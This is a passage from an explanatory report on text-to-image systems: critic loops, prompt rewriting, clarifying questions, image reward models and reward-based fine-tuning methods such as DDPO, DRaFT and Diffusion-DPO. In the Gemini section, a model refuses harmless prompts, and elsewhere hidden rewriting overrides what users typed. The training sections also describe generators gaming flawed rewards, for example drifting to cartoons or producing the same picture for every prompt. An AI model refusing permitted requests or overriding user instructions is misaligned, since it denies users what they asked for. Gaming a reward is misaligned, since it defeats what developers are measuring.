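A critic loop continues after the first complete image. A model or a set of tools finds what is wrong, the system tries to repair it, and the cycle repeats. EPIC, the system by Mun and colleagues, uses the type of error to choose the repair. For "three red cups to the left of four blue bowls", it works like this:

1. A vision-language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements: three cups, red cups, four bowls, blue bowls, and cups to the left of bowls. The program also prepares several rewrites of the prompt and generates an image from one of them.
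2. Separate tools check each requirement. An object detector supplies the counts, the positions come from the objects' outlines and estimated depth, and a matching model compares each object with its description. The result for each requirement is "satisfied", "violated" or "uncertain".
3. If a bowl has the wrong colour or one cup is missing, an editing model changes the image. If the cups are on the wrong side, the program usually generates a new image from another rewrite, because moving objects means changing the whole layout.
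4. The program stops when every requirement passes. After 32 images or edits it gives up and returns the best image so far.

The list stays fixed, whereas RAISE, an earlier system, revises its checklist after each round, so one misjudged image can alter the requirements for all later images. The table compares methods on GenEval 2 using the same generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B. The score is the Soft-TIFA geometric mean, which tends to be higher than the share of fully correct images.

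| Method | Score | Images and edits per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single image | 34.2 | 1 |
| Best of 32 | 41.6 | 32 |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| EPIC with a vision-language model instead of separate tools | 63.7 | 5.8 |
| EPIC without rewrites | 59.7 | 17.8 |

Best-of-32 used more than twice as many images as EPIC but gained only a fifth as much, so knowing which requirement failed evidently helps much more than having a single score for the whole image. Rewriting contributed more than any other component that Mun and colleagues removed, so even an elaborate critic loop gets much of its benefit from varied and more explicit prompts.

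EPIC did less well on prompts that don't come from templates. On 600 natural-language prompts, it satisfied 83.3% of the requirements, compared with 81.1% for a single image and 85.2% for RAISE. Neither difference from EPIC was statistically significant. Part of the reason is that EPIC can't repair a requirement missing from the list it makes in its first step. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited these lists, it found them complete for 98% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 74% of DrawBench's more varied ones.

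The tools are also too strict. They recognised only 62% of the requirements that images satisfied, and only 37% of those involving actions or roles, so EPIC often keeps working on an image that is already correct. On GenEval 2, repeated repairs also slightly lowered an automatic quality rating between the first candidate and the final image.

How well a critic loop works depends on the language model that runs it. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model edit the whole generation pipeline, for example by adding a separate prompt for one region of the picture, and saves successful repairs for later use. With the image generator LongCat-Image, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the GenEval 2 score from 31.3 to 54.8. Gemma-4-E4B, a much smaller language model, raised it only from 16.4 to 21.9. The smaller model's starting score was also lower with the same image generator, so a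 weak planner can lower the score before any repairs begin.

### Drawing by writing code

A language model can also draw the picture without an image generator, by writing code. Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a web page that builds the picture from shapes, lines and text. The model could search the web for facts but couldn't load photographs. Its strict score on GenOlympiad was 40.5, compared with 23.9 for Nano Banana Pro, the highest-scoring image model.

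Code suits exact requests because a loop that runs 23 times draws 23 dice. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 40.8 on quantity and precision, so most of these tasks need more than a correct loop. It scored 27.5 on world knowledge, where web searches probably helped.

GPT-5.6 Sol did both jobs, rewriting prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 and drawing by code, so its results separate the thinking from the drawing:

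| Axis | Rewriting for GPT-Image-2.5 | Drawing by code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent computation | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text fidelity | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Quantity and precision | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Symbolic systems | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| Overall | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The two methods perform about equally on computation and text, which suggests that the language model's reasoning accounts for most of the success. Code does better when the picture needs exact geometry, as with molecular diagrams and perspective.

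The pictures are less attractive, though. GPT-4.1 rated their appearance from 0 to 10 and gave GPT-6 Astra 4.61, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro. Seedream 5.0 Pro, an ordinary image model, scored about the same as Astra, at 4.62. Code is probably already the better choice for diagrams and charts, but not for convincing photographs.

### Filling in what the user left open

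The rewritten GenEval prompt specifies black and navy blue backpacks, though the original didn't mention those colours. An image has to show some colour, so the system must choose one even if a language model doesn't write it down. But a rewriter can choose badly, and it can also change something the user did specify. Liang and colleagues, for example, attributed the extra lettering in GPT-Image-2's pictures to automatic rewriting.

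In a UC Berkeley experiment with 1,891 participants, automatic rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%, The Decoder reports. Kamath and colleagues measured gains from rewriting, probably because the two studies used different standards for success. Their judges accepted any picture that fitted a short prompt. A user with a particular picture in mind can get a worse result when a rewriter adds details that don't belong in it.

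Companies also rewrite prompts for safety and diversity. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists rewriting by ChatGPT among the model's safety measures. In early trials, pictures of people tended to show young, white women, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. The Decoder published what it describes as the hidden instructions, which required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender. For a prompt like "a doctor", this replaces the model's arbitrary default with a deliberate choice, and both are consistent with the prompt. But the added details can contradict a prompt that already implies who should be in the picture.

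### Gemini's historical images

Google ran into this problem in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating images of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reports that the app produced racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and non-white people when they asked for the Founding Fathers of the United States. Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

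Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to look alike, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that users who specify a type of person, or a cultural or historical setting, should get what they ask for.

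Raghavan didn't say whether the system rewrote prompts, changed the image model or did both, so we can't tell whether rewriting was at fault. But the case shows that a hidden adjustment can override a prompt. The image model may have followed its instructions correctly and still produced a picture that contradicted what the user typed. Rewording the prompt is a poor remedy because the user can't see what they are working against. A visible rewrite, like the one OpenAI provides to developers, at least lets them find the cause.

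### Asking instead of guessing

A system can also ask the user about missing details. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three prototypes built at Google DeepMind. Each uses a language model to list what might be in the picture, with a probability and an importance score for each possibility. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the list might include a fork, with a probability of 35%. Users can see and correct the list.

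One prototype chooses its next question with a formula:

> priority = importance × entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all the options are equally likely. Suppose the system considers four cuisines equally likely for the breakfast and four kinds of wood equally likely for the table, so each attribute has an entropy of 2 bits. If the importance is 0.9 for the cuisine and 0.2 for the wood, multiplying importance by entropy gives priorities of 1.8 and 0.4, and the system asks about the cuisine. The other two prototypes let the language model choose the question. The most successful one relied on the conversation and some general principles, such as not asking for the same information twice, and didn't consult the list.

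To test the prototypes, Hahn and colleagues used a second language model as a simulated user. It had a detailed description of a target image but gave the system only a short prompt, then answered 15 questions. These are the VQAScores for how well the final image matched the detailed description:

| Image collection | No questions | Best prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| ImageInWords | 0.37 | 0.66 |
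| DesignBench | 0.35 | 0.96 |

Large gains are almost inevitable, because without the questions the image model was not given most of the description. A harder comparison would be to give users the same amount of time to write a longer prompt themselves. The score levelled off after about ten questions.

Human raters ranked four images by how close they came to the target. Three came from different prototypes that ask questions, and the fourth was generated without questions. Hahn and colleagues report that an image from a prototype came first more than 80% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance. For content, the image made without questions came first in 13% to 22% of cases, only somewhat below the 25% chance level. The prototypes' advantage was clearer for style, where that image came first in 3% to 16% of cases.

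Questions also take up the user's time, and raters found fault with up to 14% of them, mostly because they were too long or gathered nothing new. One prototype asked whether there should be a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. In a separate survey of 143 people who regularly generate images, 55% said that repeatedly revising prompts frustrated them often or very often, and about 60% thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help. They were rating a proposed feature, so the survey is better evidence of demand than of how many questions people would tolerate per picture.

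## How do reward models learn what people want from an image?

Developers use reward models to judge images in bulk, because asking users what they want only works for one picture at a time. A reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a score that estimates how much people would like the image. Developers can use the score to choose among several images or to train a generator.

Most reward models learn from people's comparisons of two or more images generated from the same prompt. People choose the image they prefer or rank them all. Comparisons avoid the problem that one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3, although Wiles and colleagues found that side-by-side choices were often inconsistent too.

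### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The reward model gives each image a score *r* for its prompt, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one image to the other:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

Suppose image A scores 1.5 and image B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

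Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable, by lowering this loss:

> loss = −log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image)

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. When both images in every training pair share a prompt, the data therefore don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. A picture of a pigeon and a picture of a bathroom may not be equally good even if both score 1.5.

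The formula also assumes that preferences add up across pairs of images. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. People's choices can break this rule if they judge one pair by its colours and another by the number of objects.

### ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from prompts that real users wrote, with four to nine images for each. Hired annotators rated every image and then ranked the images for each prompt. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs of images, and the 8,878 usable prompts yielded 136,892 pairs. The reward model adds a small scoring network to BLIP, a network that combines image and text features.

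*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people generating images for themselves. Users of a web app typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Kirstain and colleagues trained a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 users. Like CLIP's original score, the resulting PickScore measures how close the image's vector is to the prompt's, but training moved the vectors so that the images people prefer tend to be closer to the prompt.

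PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges. Random guessing scores 56.8% because ties earn partial credit. The judges were friends and colleagues of Kirstain's team and didn't know what each user had in mind. The result shows that the model predicts a user's choice slightly better than another person does, which is a much weaker claim than the team's term "superhuman" suggests.

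*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced a larger collection, with 798,090 choices and images from a wider range of sources. Its reward model, HPSv2, is also a fine-tuned version of CLIP.

Reward models do best on the kind of data they were trained on. On Pick-a-Pic's test, ImageReward scored 61.1%, behind PickScore and barely above the 60.8% of an untuned CLIP model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse order on ImageReward's own test data, with 65.1% for ImageReward and 61.6% for PickScore. Each model has apparently learned something about its particular judges, prompts and generators as well as about what people like in general.

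### More votes and vision-language models

For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million choices over images from 16 generators, along with real photographs that set an upper limit for quality. They replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL. To allow for doubtful labels, HPSv3 predicts an average score and a margin of uncertainty for each image, then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores. If the average scores differ by 1, the ordinary formula gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance of being chosen. If that difference has a standard deviation of 2, the probability drops to about 65%. Training then penalizes the model less for an unexpected choice, so a few careless labels distort it less.

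The largest of these collections comes from the Arena Leaderboard, which ranks generators by public votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026. The researchers removed careless voters and randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the model less sensitive to such surface features.

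| Reward model | Choices | Who chose | Built on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | Hired annotators | BLIP |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | Users of a web app | CLIP |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 | Annotators | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL |
| Arena reward model (2026) | about 5 million | Arena voters | – |

Some newer reward models write out a judgement instead of only calculating a number. UnifiedReward, for example, writes its rating as text, in whole numbers, so it can't express small differences between images. *RationalRewards* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. On three tests of agreement with human choices, the model beat all the open reward models that output only a number, and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

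### How an attractive wrong image wins

A single preference mixes how good an image looks with how well it matches the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a pigeon with packages tied to its back, and each picture's score is the sum of one score for looks and one for matching the prompt. A beautiful picture with loose packages gets 2 for looks and 0 for the match. A plain picture with the packages tied on gets 0.5 and 1. The totals are 2.0 and 1.5, so the formula predicts that 62% of people will choose the picture with loose packages. That may accurately predict people's choices, but it is a bad guide to which picture follows the prompt.

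Instructions to annotators can make a reward model more likely to favor an image's quality over its match to the prompt. Xu and colleagues told their annotators that, for most tasks, "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment", with fidelity covering realism and beauty. An image that clearly matched the prompt better could still rank higher, but only if it was just slightly worse in other ways. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to consider beauty, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and let them decide how to weigh the three. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes ones that matched the prompt less well.

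Su and colleagues tested how well reward models judge the match between image and caption alone. They showed each model one image with two captions, one of them wrong, and checked which caption scored higher. Since the image is the same both times, its beauty can't affect the result. The table gives average accuracy over eight such tests and accuracy on one of them, WhatsUp, which covers positions such as "A is above B". The first column shows how often each model predicts human choices in ImageReward's test data. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

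| Model | Human choices | Captions, average | Captions, positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 48.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 50.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 85.9% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-2B, no preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on human choices | 66.3% | 78.4% | 73.2% |
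| Qwen3-2B, trained on choices and caption pairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |

The three models from 2023 do no better than chance on positions. They probably inherited this weakness from CLIP and BLIP, since CLIP does no better. HPSv3 has a much stronger base, but Su and colleagues argue that preference training damaged it. HPSv3 scores 76.5%, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, which they take to be its base model. But Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as the base, so some of that gap may be the difference between the two Qwen models.

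Su and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They trained Qwen3-2B, a small vision-language model, on ImageReward's data. It became much better at predicting people's choices, but its average score on the caption tests fell by seven points. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, flaws and content at once, so a network can predict many choices from looks alone, and little in the training preserves its ability to count or tell left from right. Training fewer of the weights, or using an adapter, helped only slightly.

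### Separating beauty from faithfulness

Su and colleagues' remedy is to add training pairs that have the same image but different captions. The reasoning follows from splitting the score into two parts:

> *r*(image, prompt) = looks(image) + match(image, prompt)

When the model compares two captions for one image, the "looks" part is the same for both and cancels out, so only the match can lower the loss. Su and colleagues made 37,444 such pairs from existing collections, for example by swapping two objects' colours, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. Adding them to ImageReward's data brought the caption average back to 85.3% without reducing accuracy on human choices, but accuracy on another test of spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%.

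The caption tests have the same format as the added training pairs, which could inflate the scores. MJ-Bench is a more independent check that uses pairs of images generated from the same prompt, with human labels for which image matches it better. The added training pairs raised accuracy on MJ-Bench from 62.4% to 68.0%, and on its counting examples from 66.1% to 75.0%. So they also help the model judge generated images, but it still picks the worse match about a third of the time.

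Researchers can also vary the image while keeping its beauty roughly constant. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) paired an image generated from a correct prompt with one generated from a version with altered details, and people checked each pair. Both images should look about equally good, so the spatial error distinguishes them.

A more direct solution is to ask people separate questions. *Learning Multi Dimensional Human Preference for Text to Image Generation* (2024) collected separate choices for beauty, detail, match to the prompt and overall preference, and people's choices varied with the question. The Arena model's preference score doesn't explicitly check the prompt, so the researchers who trained it add one score for whether the requested content is present and another that penalises unwanted additions. With separate scores, developers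 can set the balance between beauty and faithfulness instead of accepting the balance implied by voters' choices.

### Marking what is wrong

Even a separate score for the match doesn't show which part of the image is wrong. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected more detailed labels for about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Three annotators looked at each image and did the following:

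1. They clicked on places with artifacts and on places that contradicted the prompt. Each click counted as a small disc, and averaging the discs across annotators produced two heatmaps.
2. They marked the words of the prompt that the image left out or got wrong.
3. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict all of these labels. Its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.69 for plausibility and 0.60 for beauty, but only 0.47 for match to the prompt. When it marked a word as misrepresented, it was right about 61% of the time, and it found only 34% of the words that people had marked. Its misalignment heatmaps were much less accurate than its artifact heatmaps. Liang and colleagues suggest that the labels are noisy, since missing objects are hard to mark.

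They also found that PickScore's correlation with the separate human scores was 0.35 for match to the prompt, 0.13 for beauty and 0.01 for plausibility. This is some evidence against the idea that preference models mostly reward beauty. But the comparison covers images for many different prompts, while PickScore was trained only to compare images for the same prompt. It could still favour the prettier of two images for one prompt.

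*ImageDoctor* (2025) uses a vision-language model to predict the same scores and heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues replace heatmaps with a list of defects, because the size of a marked area depends on the radius chosen for each click, not on the size of the flaw, and because there is no way to link a reason to a particular flaw in a heatmap. Each defect has a box, a type (artifact or misalignment), a description and an importance from 1 to 100. For the pigeon, a defect might have a box around the packages, the type "misalignment", the description "the packages are not tied to the bird" and an importance of 70.

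Zhang and colleagues' annotators wrote a short description for each box, and the whole job took about two minutes per image. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then expanded the descriptions and assigned the importance scores. When people rated the importance of 500 defects on a five-level scale, they chose the same level as Gemini 65% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. The scores are therefore reasonable but rough, and they are a model's estimate of what matters to people.

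Zhang and colleagues trained a vision-language model on these lists, and it located and described defects better than leading commercial models did. A list like this is easier to act on than a score because an editing model can use the box and the description to repair the image. Such a list also reflects the annotators' disagreement about where a flaw is.

### Whose taste do the data record?

People often disagree about which image is better. Xu and colleagues found that, on 778 pairs of images, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time. The choices of the reward model ImageReward matched an annotator's 65.3% of the time, about as often as another annotator's did.

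The remaining room for improvement depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If annotators all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, even a perfect model could predict an individual's choice at most 65% of the time. If they split about 78% to 22% on every pair, a perfect model would reach 78%. Either pattern would produce 65.3% agreement, so an accuracy in the mid-60s may be close to the limit or well below it.

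Dropping pairs that people disagree on is one way to get cleaner data. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair outside the Midjourney data, and trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. This removes careless mistakes, but also pairs on which people have different tastes. Keeping those pairs doesn't capture the difference in taste either. If 60% of people prefer a glossy image and 40% a plainer one, the Bradley-Terry model scores the glossy image about 0.4 higher, whether everyone slightly prefers it or two groups have strong, opposite preferences.

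The choice of annotators matters too. Screening makes labels more consistent, partly by selecting people who share the screeners' taste. Xu and colleagues tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and other annotators. Nearly 96% of those hired had at least a college-level education. Ma and colleagues required annotators to match at least 16 of 20 choices made by professional artists. Pick-a-Pic's users came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and the detailed labels that Liang and colleagues collected came from 27 people.

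The preferences a reward model learns may not carry over to other regions. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared four reward models, including ImageReward and HPSv2, with human ratings from a Southeast Asian image collection. On 500 random pairs, the best model favored the image people had rated higher only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The test was harsh because ties counted as misses and the images in each pair probably didn't share a prompt. Even so, the result doesn't support using these models unchecked in a region whose ratings they weren't trained on.

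Developers could also fit a reward to each person. Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these histories to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons, and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices from that user. Most people have no such history, so a system would have to learn their taste from far fewer choices or rely on average preferences.

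## How is a model trained on feedback?

Best-of-N uses a reward model to choose among N finished images, so each picture takes about N times as much computation. Training uses the same kind of score to change the generator's weights, so that a single image is more likely to score well. But the score is one number, computed only after dozens of denoising steps, and it doesn't show how to change millions of weights. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to turn scores, or choices between images, into weight changes.

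### Imitating the images people liked

The simplest method is to generate many images, find out which ones people consider good, and continue ordinary training with more weight on those. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. They wrote about 2,700 prompts that combined objects with counts, colours and backgrounds, such as "two green dogs in a city". People marked each of 27,528 generated images as a good or bad match, and skipped about 5% as too hard to judge.
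2. They trained a small network on CLIP's vectors to predict the marks, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. For each good image, the network also had to pick the real prompt ("red dog") from altered versions ("green dog").
3. They fine-tuned the generator on its own images, weighting each one by its predicted mark.

The last step lowers this loss:

> loss = average over generated images of [−reward × log *p*(image | prompt)] + *β* × average over web images of [−log *p*(image | caption)]

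Here *p* is the probability that the generator produces the image. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a diffusion model, so training uses the denoising error in place of −log *p*. The loss weights each image by its reward, so an image with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with 0.1. The second part of the loss is ordinary training on web images, which keeps the model from drifting too far towards its own images.

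Nine raters compared the fine-tuned model with the original on each of 120 prompts. In 50% of cases, at least seven of the nine said the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. On image quality, at least seven preferred the original in 15% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 10%. Fine-tuning worsened FID on COCO from 13.97 to 16.76, or to 26.59 when Lee and colleagues trained on the labelled images alone. Some of the fine-tuned model's images had garish colours or repeated objects.

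The same reward network gave a similar gain without any fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four it scored highest, at least seven raters preferred these to random images in 46% of cases, with no loss of quality. In a direct comparison with these selected images, raters more often judged the fine-tuned model's images a better match to the prompt (20% of cases against 10%) but less often judged them higher in quality (3% against 20%). The fine-tuned model's main advantage was that it didn't need the extra images.

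This kind of training can only reinforce what the original model already draws. If none of the collected images shows a dolphin riding a bike, the model has no good example to imitate.

### Treating each denoising step as a decision

In May 2023, two teams independently used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes those that lead to high rewards more likely. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called DDPO. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same approach with an added penalty.

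Both methods avoid the probability of the whole image and use the probability of each step instead. At every step, the network predicts a centre for each value in the latent, and the sampler adds random noise with a known spread σ. The probability of the step then follows from the bell curve:

> log *p*(step) = −(new value − predicted centre)² / (2σ²) + constant

Suppose the predicted centre is 0.30 and the noise happens to produce 0.35. If the finished image gets a high reward, training moves the predicted centre towards 0.35, which makes that step more likely next time. If the reward is negative, training moves the centre away. The update adds these changes over all steps and images:

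> change in weights ∝ average over images of [reward × sum over steps of the gradient of log *p*(step)]

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make the step more probable. Most of the random differences between images are unrelated to the reward, and their effects tend to cancel over many images, so the combined update favors the kind of step that leads to higher scores. The program then generates new images with the updated model and repeats the process.

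The reward can come from any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, and the model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth out detail. To reward images that matched their prompts, they had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image, then used a text-similarity score to measure how well the description covered the prompt. The prompts paired 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

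Before training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on this prompt alone would probably have failed, because no image would have earned a high reward. But the model also learned from prompts about other animals, and this improved its images for the dolphin prompt. The fine-tuned model also got better at following prompts outside the training set, including "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam".

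Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although style wasn't an explicit part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing household chores are usually cartoons in the training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the reward is flawed, because a drawing would score higher than an equally faithful photograph.

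Fan and colleagues' penalty limits such drift. Their method, DPOK, maximises:

> *α* × reward − *β* × KL(fine-tuned model, original model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The fine-tuned and original models add the same amount of noise at each step, so here the divergence depends only on the squared distance between their predicted centres. A larger *β* keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the original.

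Fan and colleagues used DPOK to train a separate model for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park", with ImageReward as the reward. They compared DPOK with reward-weighted fine-tuning on 20,000 images, the same number DPOK generated during training. On average, eight raters preferred DPOK's images for both quality and match to the prompt. Fan and colleagues attribute the advantage to online training, in which each new batch of images comes from the latest version of the model. Reward-weighted fine-tuning uses a fixed set of images from the original model, and after a while these no longer reflect the mistakes the model is making.

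Fan and colleagues' most striking example is the prompt "Four roses", which is also a brand of whiskey. The original model tended to draw whiskey, and the fine-tuned one drew flowers. Training on one prompt at a time isn't practical, though. When they trained on 183 DrawBench prompts together, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58. They used the same prompts and reward model for training and testing, so the result shows that the method can raise a score, but not that the model follows new prompts better.

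### Sending the reward's gradient back through the sampler

A policy gradient, as DDPO's kind of update is called, uses only the value of the reward. But most reward models are neural networks, so a program can also calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score. It can trace that effect back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, a procedure called backpropagation. ReNO uses such gradients to improve the starting noise for one image. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used them to change the model itself, with a method called DRaFT. The objective is simply the average reward of the finished images:

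> maximise the average of *r*(image generated from the prompt and starting noise, prompt)

Backpropagation uses the intermediate results of every step, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated about a terabyte for 50 steps of Stable Diffusion. Their method, AlignProp, halves this by training only an adapter. It also stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest, which brings the total down to 15 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a single graphics card.

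Both teams found that tracing the reward through all 50 steps worked badly. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests, the model produced the same picture for every prompt within two passes through the training data. They solved this by tracing the reward through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50, for each update. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients grew uncontrollably as they included more steps, and they got the best results for the computing time used by tracing only the last step.

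Training on the last step can be enough, even though the layout forms early, because one adapter serves every step and a change learned at the end also affects the beginning. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by switching the adapter on for only part of the process, and found that it mattered in the early steps too. But their DRaFT comparisons of different numbers of steps used rewards for beauty and general preference. For prompts about counts or positions, these comparisons don't rule out the argument by Prabhudesai and colleagues that a method has to reach the early steps to change an image's content.

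When the reward was a score for beauty, DRaFT reached a given score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. In a larger run that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the beauty score, the trained model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model followed it less than half the time. Users can weaken the effect of the training afterwards by multiplying the adapter's weights by a number below one.

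This faster method is less flexible because the reward must be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the image changes the score smoothly. CLIP and ImageReward are differentiable. A program that counts boxes and checks whether there are exactly four isn't, because changing a pixel slightly usually leaves the count unchanged. One way around this, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), is to train a differentiable network to imitate the score. Either way, the generator can learn only what the reward model recognises. PickScore and HPSv2 judge positions no better than chance, so a generator trained on them is unlikely to learn to place objects on the correct side.

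### Learning from choices without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on people's choices between images, without a reward model. Researchers first developed it for language models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the problems DPO was meant to solve: reinforcement learning is unstable, needs fresh samples for every update, requires several large models in memory, and can exploit flaws in the reward model.

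The method starts from the objective behind DPOK, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Mathematicians can write down the ideal solution, in which the probability of each image is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / *β*) and rescaled so that everything adds up to one. Solving this for the reward gives:

> reward = *β* × log [*p*(image) under the ideal model / *p*(image) under the original model] + a term that depends only on the prompt

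The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The chance that people prefer image A to image B then depends only on the generator and its original version:

> P(A preferred to B) = *σ*(*β* × [log (*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)) − log (*p*(B) / *p*₀(B))])

Here *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is the probability under the original, and *σ*(*z*) is 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Suppose training has made A twice as probable as it was and B half as probable, and *β* is 1. The difference between the logarithms is log 4, or 1.39, so the formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer A. If people did choose A, the prediction is good, so the loss is low. Training the generator to predict the recorded choices thus serves the same purpose as fitting a reward model and then maximising it.

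Diffusion models again lack a usable probability for the whole image. Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO gets around this with two approximations, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) outlines. It replaces the loss for the whole denoising path with an upper bound that involves one step at a time, then replaces the probability of each step with the denoising error. Each update takes a chosen and a rejected image, adds noise to both, and has the model in training and a frozen copy of the original predict that noise. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss in this form:

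> Δ = [error(chosen) − original error(chosen)] − [error(rejected) − original error(rejected)]
>
> loss = −log *σ*(−*k* × Δ)

The factor *k* combines *β*, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the original model has an error of 0.20 on both images, and the model in training has an error of 0.18 on the chosen image and 0.21 on the rejected one. Then Δ is −0.03, and with a *k* of 50 the loss falls to 0.20.

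The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can improve even when the model gets worse at producing both images. If the error on the chosen image rises to 0.21 but the error on the rejected one rises to 0.24, Δ is again −0.03 and the loss improves by the same amount.

Diffusion-DPO generates no images during training, so it takes little compute to run on existing collections of choices such as Pick-a-Pic. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a variant called D3PO uses the noisy images from the model's own generation process instead of adding noise to finished ones.

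### Why the two images should look alike

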